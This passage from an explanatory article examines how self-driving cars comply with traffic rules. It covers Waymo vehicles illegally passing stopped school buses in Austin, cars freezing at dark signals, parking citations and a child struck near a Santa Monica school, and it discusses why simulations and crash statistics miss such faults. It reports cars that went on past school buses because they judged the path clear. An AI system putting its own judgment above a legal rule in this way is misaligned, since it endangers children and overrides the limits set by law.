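The same simulation would have shown nothing wrong on 12 January, because a car that receives the true state of the signals never needs to ask someone in Michigan about them. It would catch a Tesla that runs a light it knows is red, but not one that misreads the light. An agent that never runs a red light in SUMO with the simulator's own checks switched off has therefore passed a real test of whether it chooses to obey signals, but its makers would need different evidence that it can read them correctly. Recognizing signals, which the simulation leaves out, was the subject of a December 2025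 meeting where Waymo and the Austin school district reviewed data collected on the light patterns of school buses.

### Exceptions and habits

Waymo said its cars had proceeded cautiously when nobody was in their path, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. This would be a sensible exception to many rules, and human drivers often make it at empty junctions. But the law on school buses does not allow it, because children may suddenly appear from in front of the bus. In one of the Austin cases, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The student may have been clear of the car's path, so Waymo's statement could still be accurate, but if the car waits until the stop arm is withdrawn, the software does not have to judge whether the path is clear.

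The Tesla complaints about crossing double yellow lines raise the opposite problem, because crossing a line can be justified, like leaving the road at the pothole in the SYMPLEX experiment. NHTSA did not specify in its summary whether anything was in the way. Counting line crossings cannot distinguish a car that ignores the line from one that has learned when it may cross, and only the recordings could show which the Teslas did.

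A car can also fail by following rules too strictly. Lung and Carlson report that during a major power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic because the traffic lights were out. Human drivers usually take turns at a junction with no working lights. An agent trained to wait for green would never get its signal to go, and a test in which the lights always work would not reveal this problem.

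An unwritten rule may matter more in the case of a Waymo that struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. She had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. Waymo says that its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, and that in its peer-reviewed model a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. If those speeds are right, the impact had at most about 18% of the energy it would have had with the human driver, because energy grows with the square of speed.

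That comparison starts when the child appears. Many careful drivers would already have slowed for a double-parked car outside a school with children and a crossing guard nearby, even where the speed limit did not require it. NHTSA said it would examine how the car was meant to behave near schools at such times, which includes its speed before the child ran out.

### A ticket without a driver

When a driverless car breaks a rule, the fine goes to the company. Austin's school district issued $300 tickets for the bus violations. The city has also given Waymo's cars 83 parking citations since 2024, totaling $9,325. Stopping in tow-away zones accounted for 64 of them, according to Digital Trends' *Waymo's driverless cars keep getting parking tickets in Austin*, which draws on city records obtained by The Wall Street Journal. The company has paid most of the citations and successfully disputed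 some.

Unlike the fines in the simulated experiments, a parking ticket changes a car's behavior only if it prompts the company's engineers to change the software. An average fine of $112 is a weak incentive for a company of Waymo's size, and a recall investigation is a much stronger incentive. Waymo repaired its whole fleet within weeks of the Atlanta video and NHTSA's first inquiry.

Shared software explains both the quick repair and the concentrated errors. People park badly for many different reasons, but cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same kind of place. The 12 citations in Waymo's recall filing all fell within 51 days. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported, the fleet drove roughly 15 million miles in that time, or about 1.2 million miles per citation, so a test drive of ordinary length would almost certainly have missed the fault.

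### Fewer crashes and a broken rule

There is good reason to think that Waymo's cars crash less than people do. Digital Trends reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found that the cars were involved in fewer crashes per mile across four cities, including Austin. *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, from FOX 7 Austin, reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than human benchmarks, or about 92 per cent fewer.

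Such a ratio is more reliable when it is based on more crashes. Suppose human drivers would have had 120 crashes of some type over the same distance and the fleet had 10. The ratio is 12, but a count of 10 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 5 to 18, so the true ratio could be between about 6.5 and 25. Even the lower end would be a large improvement. The benchmark also has to come from people driving on similar roads, since a mile in central San Francisco is not comparable to a mile of rural motorway.

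A fleet can have this record and still break the school-bus rule regularly, because breaking the rule seldom leads to a crash. Waymo says it meets thousands of school buses a week. If it meets 5,000 in each of 36 school weeks and illegally passes one in 1,000, it commits 180 violations a year. If a child steps into the car's path in one of every 200 violations, and the car avoids the child nine times out of ten, the violations cause 0.09 collisions a year, or about one every 11 years.

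The same fleet would drive about 100 million miles a year. Human drivers would have about 190 crashes over that distance, at the rate Feng and colleagues used for their comparison. If the fleet had 60, the bus violations would add less than a tenth of a crash. Nobody could detect the violations from crash statistics, and stopping them would not visibly improve those statistics. The parents at the bus stop would still be right to object, because the rule exists to protect the one child in 200.

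Waymo's chief safety officer says that its vehicles also obey the rule on stopped school buses better than people do, and notes that human drivers in Austin used to pass school buses illegally more than 10,000 times a year. But there are far more human drivers than Waymos, so a fair comparison needs the number of times each group encountered a stopped bus, including the times it waited. NHTSA asked Waymo for its number in December 2025. Bus cameras provide only part of the number for human drivers, because they record the cars that pass but not how many stop.
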